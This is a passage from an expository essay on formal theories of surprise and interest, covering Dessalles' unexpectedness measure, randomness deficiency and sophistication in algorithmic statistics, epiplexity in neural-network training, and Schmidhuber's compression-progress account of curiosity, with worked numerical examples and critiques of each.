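U(s₁ and s₂) ≥ Cw(s₁) + Cw(s₂) − C(s₁) − C(s₂|s₁).

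If neither situation is unexpected alone, Cw equals C for each, and the bound simplifies to C(s₂) − C(s₂|s₁). The strength of a coincidence is then the number of bits that knowing s₁ saves in describing s₂.

The parallels between Abraham Lincoln and John Kennedy are the usual example. They were elected to Congress in 1846 and 1946 and to the presidency in 1860 and 1960, and their successors, both called Johnson, were born in 1808 and 1908. Suppose each date takes 6 bits to describe on its own and the rule "a century later" takes 5. Using the rule for the first pair of dates saves 1 bit. Reusing it for the other two pairs saves 6 bits each, for a total of 13. The presidents' fame also strengthens the effect, because well-known people take few bits to name. An interval of 87 years would weaken it, because 87 takes more bits to describe than 100.

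The inequality omits the bits needed to specify which facts to compare. Hundreds of facts are known about the two presidents' lives, and whoever compiled the list kept the ones that matched. Naming three facts out of 100 equally available ones takes 17 bits, which is more than the 13 bits saved. The coincidence remains surprising only to the extent that elections and successors come to mind more readily than other facts. Dessalles counts the bits needed to introduce a feature elsewhere in the theory, so he could add them to the coincidence formula too.

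Chance meetings are a harder test, because here distance increases the surprise. Dessalles (2011), in *Coincidences and the Encounter Problem*, considers two colleagues from Paris who run into each other in a Guatemalan village. The world has to bring both of them there, which costs the complexity of the place twice. The observer describes the place once and then names the colleague, so the difference is

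U ≥ C(place) − C(person).

If the village takes 20 bits to specify and the colleague takes 5, the meeting's unexpectedness, U, is 15 bits. Specifying a particular stranger among two million Parisians would take 21 bits, so U would fall to −1. The formula also applies to meeting a film star behind an obscure building close to home, since it depends on how hard the place is to specify rather than its distance.

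A common cause removes the surprise of a coincidence. If some explanation H makes both events easy to produce, producing the pair takes only about Cw(H) bits. Once the colleagues remember that they booked the same tour, their meeting is hardly surprising. Telepathy would also explain the meeting, but for most people it takes more bits to produce than two independent journeys, so it doesn't lower Cw.

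### Recency and distance

Recent events are easier to describe because the observer can locate them by counting back from the present. An event of duration a that happened a time T ago takes log₂(T/a) bits to locate. An hour-long event takes 7.4 bits if it happened a week ago and 13.1 bits if it happened a year ago. All else being equal, the week-old event is 5.7 bits more unexpected.

Dessalles (2008), in *The "next door" effect (proximity)*, adds the generation side. If such events happen about once in every period R, the world has to choose one of R/a slots, and the duration a cancels out:

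U ≥ log₂(R/T).

For something that happens about once a year, this gives 8.5 bits if it happened yesterday, 5.7 if it happened a week ago, 3.6 after a month and zero after a year. Every doubling of the time removes one bit. Every doubling of distance on a map removes two, because the number of places within a distance d grows with d². An accident one street away is 2 bits more unexpected than an accident two streets away. Observers seldom know the true rate, so Dessalles suggests that they use the most recent or nearest case they remember.

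These are definite predictions, and they don't follow from surprisal alone, because an accident is equally improbable in every street of a uniform city. Surprisal can reproduce the effect only if someone first defines the event as "an accident within this distance of me", whereas the description machine selects that event automatically.

### The eclipse

Dessalles got up at 4:30 a.m. on 28 September 2015 to watch a total eclipse of the Moon. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and he knew that this one was coming. *How can an eclipse be unexpected?* (Dessalles, 2008, later updated) argues that it was still unexpected, because "unexpected" does not mean "unanticipated". The Moon normally shines, and leaving that normal state takes special conditions. Dessalles could remember one other total eclipse, about twenty years before, so he treated the event as a lottery with one winning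 day in 20 years. This makes Cw equal to log₂(20 × 365), or 12.8 bits. The date takes no bits to describe, since it is today, so only the concept "eclipse" has to be described.

The numbers don't support the conclusion. Dessalles estimates the concept's description length from the word's frequency on the web and gets 12 bits with one search engine and 16 with another, which makes U about 1 or −3. He acknowledges this and thinks it explains why most people stayed in bed. He adds that the description is shorter for people interested in science, and for anyone who already has eclipses in mind or is looking only through the day's news.

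This adjustment to C exposes a larger problem with Cw. The world machine is supposed to work according to what the observer knows, and Dessalles knew the date of the eclipse. If the observer trusts the forecast, the machine needs almost no instructions to produce an eclipse tonight. His alternative calculation, which adds instructions for the precise alignment of Sun, Earth and Moon, has the same fault, because the alignment follows from orbits the observer believes in.

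In *Unexpectedness and Bayes' Rule*, Sileno and Dessalles define the unexpectedness U of s in a context e as the generation complexity Cw of s once e has happened, minus the description complexity C of s given e. Suppose e is the announcement of the eclipse. It lowers C by putting the concept in the observer's mind, and lowers Cw by giving the date. Both terms fall to nearly zero, so U does too. To get a large U, the observer would have to use the announcement when computing C and ignore it when computing Cw.

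Cw could instead measure the distance from an ordinary night rather than from the observer's best forecast. That is a coherent notion of rarity, but it is a different definition, and it makes predictable events count as surprising. The 29th of February comes once in 1,461 days, which is worth 10.5 bits, and it needs no extra bits to describe once the observer has checked a calendar, yet hardly anyone finds it remarkable. Similarly, Dessalles gives a car odometer reading of 66666 an unexpectedness of 13.3 bits by treating the five digits as independent choices, but a driver who has just seen 66665 knows what comes next.

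People's enjoyment of eclipses and round numbers on the dashboard looks more like interest than surprise. Dessalles (2008) adds a separate term for emotional intensity when he moves from unexpectedness (U) to interest, and that term may account for the early start better than U does.

### From bits to probability

Dessalles converts unexpectedness, U, into a subjective probability with the formula p = 2⁻ᵁ. For 66666 this gives 1 in 10,000, which is also the share of five-digit readings whose digits are all the same. The formula gives about 1 in 40,000 for the consecutive lottery run and a probability of 1 for an ordinary draw.

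The last value is far from the 1 in 14 million chance of any particular draw because it applies to a result seen after the draw. A player who asks about a ticket before the draw has already specified the numbers, so C is zero and 2⁻ᵁ equals 2 to the power −Cw, or 1 in 14 million. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) gives this as the only case in which the two expressions coincide. After the draw, the observer still has to describe the result to pick it out, so C is not zero. Saillenfest and Dessalles, in *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments*, say that 2⁻ᵁ is not a probability measure, because its values for different events can add up to more than 1, as they do for two ordinary draws.

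The formula also conflicts with Solomonoff's, in which simpler objects are more probable. But a lottery machine doesn't favour simple outcomes, so a simple result is a reason for suspicion.

### Three conjectures

*Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (Sileno and Dessalles, 2023) offers three possible reasons why it would be useful for a mind to compute the difference between two complexities: unexpectedness may generalise Bayes' rule, detect changes in how the world works, and measure the mismatch between the world's disorder and the observer's vocabulary.

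#### Bayes' rule

Let O be an observation and M a possible cause. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the cause as P(M|O) = P(O|M) P(M) / P(O). Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums:

−log₂ P(M|O) = −log₂ P(O|M) − log₂ P(M) + log₂ P(O).

Sileno and Dessalles set this beside their own formula. To produce a situation s through a cause c, the world must first produce c, at a cost of Cw(c), and then produce s from it, at a cost written Cw(s‖c). Cw(s) is the total for the cheapest cause, so

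U(s) = min over c of [Cw(s‖c) + Cw(c)] − C(s).

| Bayes' rule | Simplicity Theory | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, P(O\|M) | Cw(s‖c) | Holds if the world machine's code lengths come from probabilities |
| Prior, P(M) | Cw(c) | Holds on the same condition |
| Evidence, P(O) | C(s) | Analogy |
| Posterior, P(M\|O) | 2⁻ᵁ, for the best cause | Follows only if all the other matches hold |

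The logarithms are ordinary algebra, and the minimum over causes follows from the definition of Cw as the length of the shortest route. All four matches hold in the following example. Suppose one patient in 64 has a certain disease and three in 64 have an allergy, each condition gives half of its sufferers a rash, and nothing else causes rashes. Producing a rash takes 6 + 1 = 7 bits through the disease and 4.4 + 1 = 5.4 bits through the allergy. One patient in 32 has a rash, which corresponds to 5 bits. The allergy is the shorter route, so U is 5.4 − 5 = 0.4 bits, and 2 to the power −0.4 is about 3/4, the correct posterior probability of the allergy.

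The weak match is between P(O), the evidence in Bayes' rule, and C(s). P(O) is an average over all the causes in the observer's world model, while C(s) comes from a different machine with its own memory and shortcuts. Sileno and Dessalles connect the two through optimal coding, which gives frequent observations short descriptions. They grant that this ignores descriptions built by repetition or combination, as well as events that have never happened before. They conclude that complexity is the more general notion, but it would be equally fair to conclude that C(s) is not the evidence.

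In the Powerball example, 2⁻ᵁ is a likelihood ratio between chance and pattern, not the posterior probability of the best cause, a fair lottery. U is 11.5 bits, so 2⁻ᵁ is about 1 in 2,800. If that were the posterior, the observer should be almost certain that the draw was rigged. But an observer who began with odds of a million to one against rigging is still more than 99% sure that the draw was fair. For this observer the true evidence term is 25.3 bits, since nearly all draws are fair, and using it in place of C would make U practically zero. Unexpectedness can explain the uproar only because C differs from the evidence term, which is also why 2⁻ᵁ is not the posterior.

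The two frameworks also differ in how they treat order and context. Bayes' rule allows cause and observation to be swapped, whereas Cw requires the cause to come first. In probability theory it makes no difference whether a context counts as given or as part of the observation, but in Simplicity Theory the two calculations differ by at least the unexpectedness of the context. Sileno and Dessalles derive from this a principle of framing, by which people can leave out background that is not unexpected.

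Sileno and Dessalles apply the mapping to the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes a high probability of the DNA evidence given guilt for a high probability of guilt given the evidence. Suppose a guilty person would certainly match, the defendant was initially one of a million equally likely culprits, and the test also matches one innocent person in 100,000. Producing the match through guilt takes about 20 bits. The evidence accounts for 16.5 of them, and the remaining 3.5 or so correspond to a probability of guilt of only 1 in 11. Sileno and Dessalles suggest that prosecutors go wrong because they have a short list of suspects in mind, so guilt seems about as simple as the evidence and the difference disappears. That is a reasonable guess, though "they ignored the prior" explains the same error.

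#### Changes in the world

The second conjecture concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over the possible outcomes, so a long enough record reveals the probabilities. Sileno and Dessalles imagine a memory that works like a pile of papers, with the latest observation on top. The number of bits needed to find an item is about the logarithm of its depth. An event with probability P lies at an average depth of 1/P − 1, and for rare events the logarithm of this is close to −log₂ P. Sileno and Dessalles propose using the number of bits needed to reach this average depth as Cw. Unexpectedness is then Cw minus the number of bits needed to reach the event's current depth.

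An event that normally occurs once in 1,000 observations takes 10 bits to produce. If it last occurred eight observations ago, it takes only 3 bits to find, so U, the difference, is 7 bits. When U stays this high, the event has become more frequent, and the observer should look for a new cause.

The average depth follows from the mathematics of repeated trials, but reusing it as Cw is a proposal. The signal is also noisy, and single values can mislead badly. Even in a stable world, U for a rare event averages about 0.8 bits rather than zero, because the average of a logarithm is smaller than the logarithm of the average. Saillenfest and Dessalles use nearly the same arithmetic to explain why gamblers avoid recent winning numbers. In a lottery with 1,000 numbers, one that came up four weeks ago takes 2 bits to describe and 10 to produce, so its return would be unexpected by 8 bits, even though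 nothing about the lottery has changed.

#### Entropy and variety

The third conjecture compares the entropy of the world with the observer's variety, a term from cybernetics for the logarithm of the number of states a system can distinguish. Sileno and Dessalles redefine variety as an average description cost, which makes the gap between the two an average of U. The weather station from the first section can serve as an example, with an observer who thinks about snow more than the climate warrants:

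| Report | Probability | Cw (bits) | C (bits) | U (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

U averages −0.5 bits when each report is weighted by how often it arrives, and +0.625 bits when each is weighted by how readily it comes to the observer's mind, a weight of 2 to the power −C. Both averages are relative entropies between the two distributions, the first with a minus sign, so the first can't be positive and the second can't be negative. Both are zero when the observer's code fits the climate perfectly.

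Sileno and Dessalles compare the two averages to completeness and soundness in logic. Completeness is lower when common things are hard to describe, as a Belgian Malinois is for people who don't know dogs. Soundness is lower when easily described things, such as unicorns, rarely occur, and a positive U is a local failure of soundness.

This is the most mathematical of the three conjectures, but it requires both machines to use codes that correspond to probabilities. The codes without end markers that Dessalles used for the presidents don't meet this requirement. If sun, cloud, rain and snow have such codes, with lengths of 0, 1, 1 and 2 bits, every report becomes unexpected, by 1.125 bits on average, even when the weather is familiar.

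### Negative values

Sileno and Dessalles sometimes require U to be at least zero, partly because a negative U converts to a "probability" above 1. The stranger's −22 bits, for example, would become about four million. Bayes' rule can't produce such a value, because P(O) sums the contributions of every cause and so is never smaller than the largest of them. C(s) has no equivalent guarantee, so the condition is needed to rule such values out.

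They also give a psychological reason, which they call cognitive economy. People describe a situation only as far as it is unexpected, and a negative U means the description contains details that serve no purpose. This is a sensible rule about what to say, but it can't be a general property of U, because the third conjecture relies on U being negative for most ordinary things.

An observer who knows how the world produced a situation can use the instructions as a description, as when someone identifies a leaf by listing the ball's five turns, so C normally can't exceed Cw by more than a few bits. The stranger is an exception because the world machine needs no bits for a person who already exists, while the observer needs bits to pick her out. Counting bits for her in Cw as well would raise it to 44 bits and remove the negative value, but it would also make every stranger's death unexpected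 by 11 bits.

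## Surprise as poor fit to a model, and the split between structure and noise

Algorithmic statistics treats a surprising object as evidence against the observer's model. Kolmogorov proposed its central ideas in the 1970s, and Leonid Levin, Paul Vitányi, Nikolay Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen contributed many of the results. The field starts from a version of the lottery puzzle. Nobody would believe that a fair coin produced n zeros in a row, though every other sequence of n tosses is just as improbable. Vereshchagin and Shen point out in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) that classical probability theory does not clearly explain this difference. The algorithmic explanation is that a believable record of fair tosses has no description much shorter than itself.

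### Randomness deficiency

The simplest kind of model is a finite set A of possible outcomes, all equally likely. Picking out a member by its position in a list of A takes log₂ |A| bits. The randomness deficiency of a member x is the number of bits that the best description saves compared with this:

d(x|A) = log₂ |A| − K(x|A),

where K(x|A) is the conditional complexity of x given A. For most members, no program does much better than the position in the list. Their deficiency is close to zero, and they are typical members of A. A large deficiency means that x has a pattern that few other members share. At most about one member in 2ᶜ has a deficiency above c bits, because there are so few short programs. If A were the right model, a deficiency of 20 bits would be a one-in-a-million accident, so it is often more reasonable to conclude that the model has missed something.

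Statisticians normally test a model for one fault at a time, such as too many ones or too few changes from one bit to the next. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that randomness deficiency covers all such tests at once. Up to a constant, it is at least as large as any other score that a program can approximate from below and that obeys the same limit on false alarms. However, no program can compute it exactly.

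If A is the set of all possible Powerball draws, the deficiency of 5-6-7-8-9-10 is 11.5 bits, the same as its unexpectedness. The two quantities agree when the world is a uniform lottery over A and the observer knows A and finds the shortest description of x. Producing any member of A then takes log₂ |A| bits, so Cw(x) = log₂ |A|. Since C(x) = K(x|A), the unexpectedness Cw(x) − C(x) equals d(x|A). An observer who misses the shortest description, as most people would with the digits of π, gets a smaller unexpectedness. Deficiency can't fall more than a constant below zero, because x can always be described by its position in the list of A's members.

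The same definition works for unequal probabilities, with −log₂ P(x) in place of log₂ |A|. Randomness deficiency therefore corrects surprisal by subtracting the bits that any typical outcome would need anyway.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, build a theory of human surprise on this idea. They argue that surprising observations undermine the model the observer was using to judge probability, and suggest a different cause. Bayesian surprise requires a list of rival hypotheses, but a large deficiency can cast doubt on a model before the observer has thought of a replacement. It doesn't prove the model wrong, however. A fair Powerball may produce a deficiency of 11.5 bits or more in up to one draw in 2,800, and there are many lotteries.

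### A string with 700 ones

Once a model has failed, the observer needs a better one. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 700 ones and has no other pattern. If the length is known, the model "any string of 1,000 bits" takes almost no bits to state, but specifying the string then takes 1,000 bits. The model "any such string with 700 ones" takes about 10 bits to state, because the count could be anything from 0 to 1,000. About 2⁸⁷⁶ strings have that count, so specifying the right one takes about 876 more bits.

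| Model A | Bits to state A | Bits to pick out x | Total | Randomness deficiency of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any string | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 114 |
| Strings with 700 ones | 10 | 876 | 886 | about 0 |
| The same, with the first 100 bits of x (70 of them ones) | 98 | 788 | 886 | about 0 |
| Only x | 886 | 0 | 886 | 0 |

The deficiency of 114 bits under the first model comes from the count of ones, which that model leaves out. The second model includes the count, and x is a typical member of it. On the usual reading, the 10 bits for the count are structure and the 876 bits for the position are noise. If all 700 ones came at the start of the string, the second model would fit poorly too, because a few bits would describe the order and the deficiency would be more than 860 bits.

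The last two models have the same total length as the second, but they include noise. Each bit added to the model's description shortens the description of the data given the model by only one bit. Total length alone can't rule these models out, so the theory's criterion is the simplest model among those with the shortest total.

A good fit isn't enough either. Vereshchagin and Shen take a string x of random coin tosses and model it as a member of the set of all strings of its length except y, another random string. The string x is still a typical member, but stating the model now takes about 1,000 bits, all of them needed to name y. They also describe a theorem that if a model fits well but makes the two-part description much too long, there is a simpler model that fits about as well without the excess length.

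### The structure function and sophistication

Kolmogorov's structure function shows all the options for a single string. For each number of bits α, it gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and takes at most α bits to state:

h_x(α) = min { log₂ |A| : x ∈ A and K(A) ≤ α }.

Kolmogorov left almost no written record of the proposal, so Vereshchagin and Vitányi relied on oral history to describe its origins in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. In the example, the structure function starts at 1,000 bits and falls to 876 once α, the number of bits allowed for the model, reaches 10. It then loses one bit for each extra bit of model until it reaches zero at α = 886. The sharp fall at the start occurs where the model captures a regularity.

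A sufficient statistic is a model whose two-part description is as short as the shortest program for x, give or take c bits. Sophistication is the length of the simplest one:

soph_c(x) = min { K(A) : x ∈ A and K(A) + log₂ |A| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The program that describes A must list every member and then halt. *Algorithmic Statistics* by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi notes that the structure function becomes trivial without this condition. A short program can list all the strings that have descriptions of at most k bits, but it cannot detect when the list is complete, so it never halts. If that list were allowed as a model, it would be an excellent one for every string of complexity k, and no string would have any significant structure.

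A constant string and a random string both have low sophistication. A short program can print a thousand zeros, so the set containing only that string is a simple model. The shortest program for a thousand random coin tosses is long, but the model "any string of that length" takes almost no bits to describe, and everything else is noise. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi describes the bits of such a string as information without meaning. The dark room and the noisy television therefore both score low on sophistication, whereas entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both high for the television.

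Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar measure, effective complexity, in 1996. They consider probability distributions P for which x is typical and the sum of K(P) and the entropy of P is small. Effective complexity is the smallest K(P) among these distributions. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) explains that it agrees with sophistication up to terms that grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

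Such terms are harmless for very long strings, but here the logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so the whole structural part of the example is within the theory's margin of error. Another model chooses a count from 0 to 1,000 at random, then a string with that many ones. This model takes hardly any bits to state and gives x a code length of 886 bits, 10 for the count and 876 for the position. The total hasn't changed, but the count is now part of the noise. The example is still a useful illustration, but description length makes the count structural only once we've decided which models to allow.

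### Objections to sophistication

The best-known technical objection to sophistication is that it can depend heavily on the significance constant c. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 900 bits. One model takes 850 bits to state and gives a total description length of 900 bits, while another takes 10 bits and gives a total of 905. Raising c from 0 to 5 lowers the sophistication from 850 bits to 10. Antunes and colleagues prove that for any large enough c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when c grows by a small multiple of its own logarithm. This increase in c doesn't depend on the length of the string. They conclude that sophistication is a function of c, not a single number.

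A common reply is to penalize the slack. Coarse sophistication does this by taking the smallest value of c + soph_c(x), which is 15 in the example, and a small change in c no longer matters. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, call this a simple fix. But if a string can be compressed by only δ bits, the set of all strings of that length is a model with slack δ, so the coarse sophistication can't be much above δ, whatever structure a stricter definition would find. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) discusses this problem and offers a parameter-free version, which matches one that Bruno Bauwens had defined in *m-sophistication* (2010). These definitions remove the arbitrary constant, but they don't settle whether the count in the earlier example is structure.

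Strings with sophistication close to their length exist, but their rarity is a more serious problem. One such string can be defined as the first that lies outside every set that is small enough and has a short enough program. Finding it requires knowing which programs halt, which no algorithm can decide in general. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the probability of a randomised algorithm producing a string with no good model of α bits or fewer is at most about 2⁻ᵅ, up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length. They consider whether such strings occur in the real world a philosophical question.

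Aaronson and colleagues apply this to a cup of coffee with cream poured into it. The separate layers and the final mixture are easy to describe, but the swirls in between look complex. A short program that makes some random choices can simulate the whole process. Its possible outcomes are roughly equally likely and together form a simple model, and the swirls in any one cup are almost certainly typical of that set. The cup's sophistication is therefore low at every stage. To get a measure that rises and then falls, Aaronson and colleagues compress a blurred picture of the cup instead. In their simulation with interacting particles, this measure peaks at a value comparable to the width of the cup. The method works, but it requires someone to choose which details to blur.

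In *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), Bloem and colleagues go further and argue that many existing definitions of sophistication are unsound and that it may be impossible to measure objectively. The alternative to an objective measure is to accept that structure depends on the observer. Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the resources of the programs involved, since their argument about the coffee cup then no longer applies.

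### Structure for an observer with limited time

Simply adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication doesn't work, because every string then has the same tiny sophistication. Normally the model's program must halt on every input, which prevents a general-purpose interpreter from serving as the model. But an interpreter with a timer does halt on every input, so it can serve as the model for any string, with the string's shortest fast program as the data.

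Marc Finzi and colleagues avoid this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* by describing a random source X instead of a single string. A model is a program P that can draw samples and calculate their probabilities within T steps. The best model P* minimizes the expected length of a two-part code:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The expected length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with T steps can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

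Pseudorandom generators show how much the limit matters. One might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, so its randomness deficiency among all million-bit strings is very large. A time limit on Kolmogorov complexity makes little difference, because the generator runs fast. But an observer without the seed can't find it in any reasonable time. The program P can't contain the seed either, because P has to work for the whole source and is fixed before a seed is drawn.

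Finzi and colleagues prove that a generator with n bits of output has time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the tiny advantage that any efficient test has in telling the output from random bits. Their proof uses the counting argument again. If an efficient model often gave the outputs code words at least 10 bits shorter than n, checking the length of the code word would be an efficient way to tell them from random bits, because the model could do the same for at most one truly random string in 1,024. A secure generator, by definition, passes every such test. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though modern cryptography assumes they do.

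The old problem of rarity partly remains. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the string length. They concede that this growth rate is very modest and far below what they estimate for some natural data. The case for large amounts of structure in real data therefore depends on measurement.

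### What the experiments measured

Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the training put into them. Their quicker method measures the area between the loss curve, which records the network's average surprisal during training, and the curve's final level. If the loss averages 3.5 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is about 500,000 bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the curve never falls, and also for a simple pattern, because the curve falls at once.

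The slower method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the relative entropy between them at each step. This gives an explicit code for the student, but takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

The loss-curve method has the same weakness as the 700-ones example. A short program could start with an untrained network and train it on the data while encoding them. When the training and test sets are the same size, the total length is the same as with the loss-curve method, but almost all the bits count as noise. The area under the curve is a sensible measure of how much the network learned, but the definition of epiplexity doesn't by itself assign those bits to structure. This argument doesn't apply directly to the student-teacher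 method, because that method usually gives a shorter code for the network.

One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. All the rules have programs of nearly the same length, yet the results were very different:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
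|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Mixed, with moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

With rule 54, a network that had to predict the final row directly learned more about the moving patterns as its computing power increased. A second kind of network, which could work through the intermediate rows, suddenly did better above a certain level of computing power, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. An observer without enough computing power to run the rule can therefore need a larger model than one that can run it. Finzi and colleagues expect this drop to be unusual in natural data, where more computing generally reveals more structure.

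The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. For an observer with unlimited time, the order would make almost no difference to the total information.

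Among natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, mostly unpredictable pixels. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. Finzi and colleagues use text's higher epiplexity to help explain why training on it carries over to so many other tasks. They also re-examined an earlier method that favours training data on which the loss is falling fastest. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, this method produced higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling.

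These comparisons fit the theory, but there are few of them, and most are between kinds of data that differ in more than epiplexity. Text and images, for example, differ in almost every respect. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not how useful it is for any particular task.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses the split between structure and noise to describe which data a language model should generate for its own training. Data that are too easy have little structure and little noise, data that are too hard look like noise, and useful data are in between. A practical obstacle, according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), is that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide a network from one batch of data to the next.

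## Interest as progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, bases interest on how fast an observer is finding structure, regardless of how much structure there is in total. An observation is interesting to the extent that it lets the observer compress its whole history better than before. Schmidhuber separates this from beauty, which he equates with a short description. A beautiful thing stays beautiful once the observer has learned its regularities, but it stops being interesting. In his simplest example, a song that the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one in a completely unfamiliar style sounds arbitrary. The best choice is a song between these extremes, with new patterns that the listener can learn quickly.

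### The reward

The theory describes an agent with two main parts. A compressor keeps learning to shorten the record of everything the agent has seen and done, and a controller chooses what to do next. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = [L(M_old) + L(h|M_old)] − [L(M_new) + L(h|M_new)].

Here h is the history and M is the compressor's model. Each bracket is the total length of a two-part code. L(M) is the length of the model, and L(h|M) is the length of the residual, which is the history encoded using the model.

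Suppose the history includes a dark room, a frame of static and the 10,000 tosses with 2,000 1s:

| Part of the history | Old model + residual (bits) | New model + residual (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room, already learned | 20 + 0 | 20 + 0 | 0 |
| Static | 0 + 10,000 | 0 + 10,000 | 0 |
| Static, now memorised | 0 + 10,000 | 10,000 + 0 | 0 |
| Biased coin, when the agent learns the bias | 0 + 10,000 | 14 + 7,219 | 2,767 |
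| Biased coin, a day later | 14 + 7,219 | 14 + 7,219 | 0 |

The agent gets no reward for static, because no model shortens its description, or for the dark room, because it has nothing left to learn there. The third row shows why the reward has to count the model's own length. If it counted only the residual, the agent could earn 10,000 bits by memorising a frame of static.

Schmidhuber insists on testing both compressors on the same history. Otherwise an agent that turned from the static to a blank wall would see its bits per frame fall from 10,000 to almost none without having learned anything. He estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime's history at about 100,000 bits a second, but running two compressors over it takes a long time, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

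The agent can also earn a reward without observing anything new, like a physicist who finds a law in old measurements. This is one difference from Bayesian surprise, which requires new data if the observer has already drawn every conclusion from the old data. Schmidhuber treats Bayesian surprise as a probabilistic version of his idea and notes that he and his colleagues used it as a reward in 1995.

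Compression progress measures how one quantity changes between two moments, whereas unexpectedness and randomness deficiency measure the difference between two quantities at a single moment. Suppose an observer recognises 10,000 random-looking bits as the digits of π, which a 500-bit program can print. The observer receives a one-time reward of 9,500 bits. If the observer continues to believe that chance produced the digits, the digits' unexpectedness is also about 9,500 bits, but it does not diminish over time.

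The Powerball draw of 5-6-7-8-9-10 is the opposite case. It is unexpected by 11.5 bits the moment it appears, but the observer could already count, so the draw doesn't improve the compressor. The reward is zero unless the observer then discovers something new, such as a faulty machine. Schmidhuber rejects the usual notion of surprise and reserves the word for data with regularities that the observer hasn't yet found. By that standard the draw should have surprised nobody, which is hard to accept, so the theory works better as an account of interest than of surprise.

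### A large saving that people find dull

Schmidhuber applies the theory to science, art, music and jokes, mostly through anecdotes. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports a counterexample from Steve Rayhawk. An agent stores a long output from a pseudorandom generator, say a million bits from a 256-bit seed, and then learns the seed. It can now replace the million bits with the seed and a short program. This is enormous compression progress, but most people would find it very uninteresting.

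Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how running time is counted. If it is ignored, a short program could try every seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence. The agent could then have compressed the sequence before learning the seed, so learning it saves almost nothing. One of Schmidhuber's versions adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. Searching through all the seeds would then add about 256 bits, so learning the seed would save a few hundred bits at most. But Schmidhuber designed the theory for agents with limited computing power. They could never finish such a search, so they would receive nearly the full million for learning the seed.

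Looks suggests weighting the progress by the importance of the data, so that faces and the contents of books count and pseudorandom bits don't. This would handle the counterexample, but the weights would have to come from outside the theory, and they would explain much of what people find interesting. Looks also thinks impatience matters. People tend to choose immediate rewards over larger later ones, so they may prefer an experience that spreads out their progress, even if the total is smaller.

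### Predicting progress

In their 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a different objection, that an observer knows how much progress it has made only after making the effort. This is a practical problem for a system that chooses its own training data, since it can't train on everything to find out what was worth learning. They therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress. They argue that this is also closer to ordinary speech, in which people call a thing interesting when they feel there is more to learn about it.

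The objection applies more to the reward than to the older theory as a whole. Schmidhuber's controller was always meant to maximize expected future reward. A system he described in 1991 had a second model that learned to predict how much the first would change. This second model could learn that static hardly changed the first model in the long run, even though it kept producing very different errors.

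Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that learning to predict progress is the natural approach, but give three reasons why it is hard. An object becomes less interesting as the system learns about it, so the correct prediction keeps changing. Measuring the true progress from one object may take a full training run. And when a system trains on many examples at once, it is difficult to tell which ones produced the improvement. They ask whether the record of past progress on an object could be a simpler way to predict further progress, even for an observer who knows nothing else about it.

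### Description length against running time

Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the new object to the agent's compressed history and treat the two as one string x. The object may be noise that shortens nothing, or it may have regularities of its own, share structure with the history, or both. For example, a codebook found beside a pile of coded letters could be dull in itself but still shorten the description of every letter.

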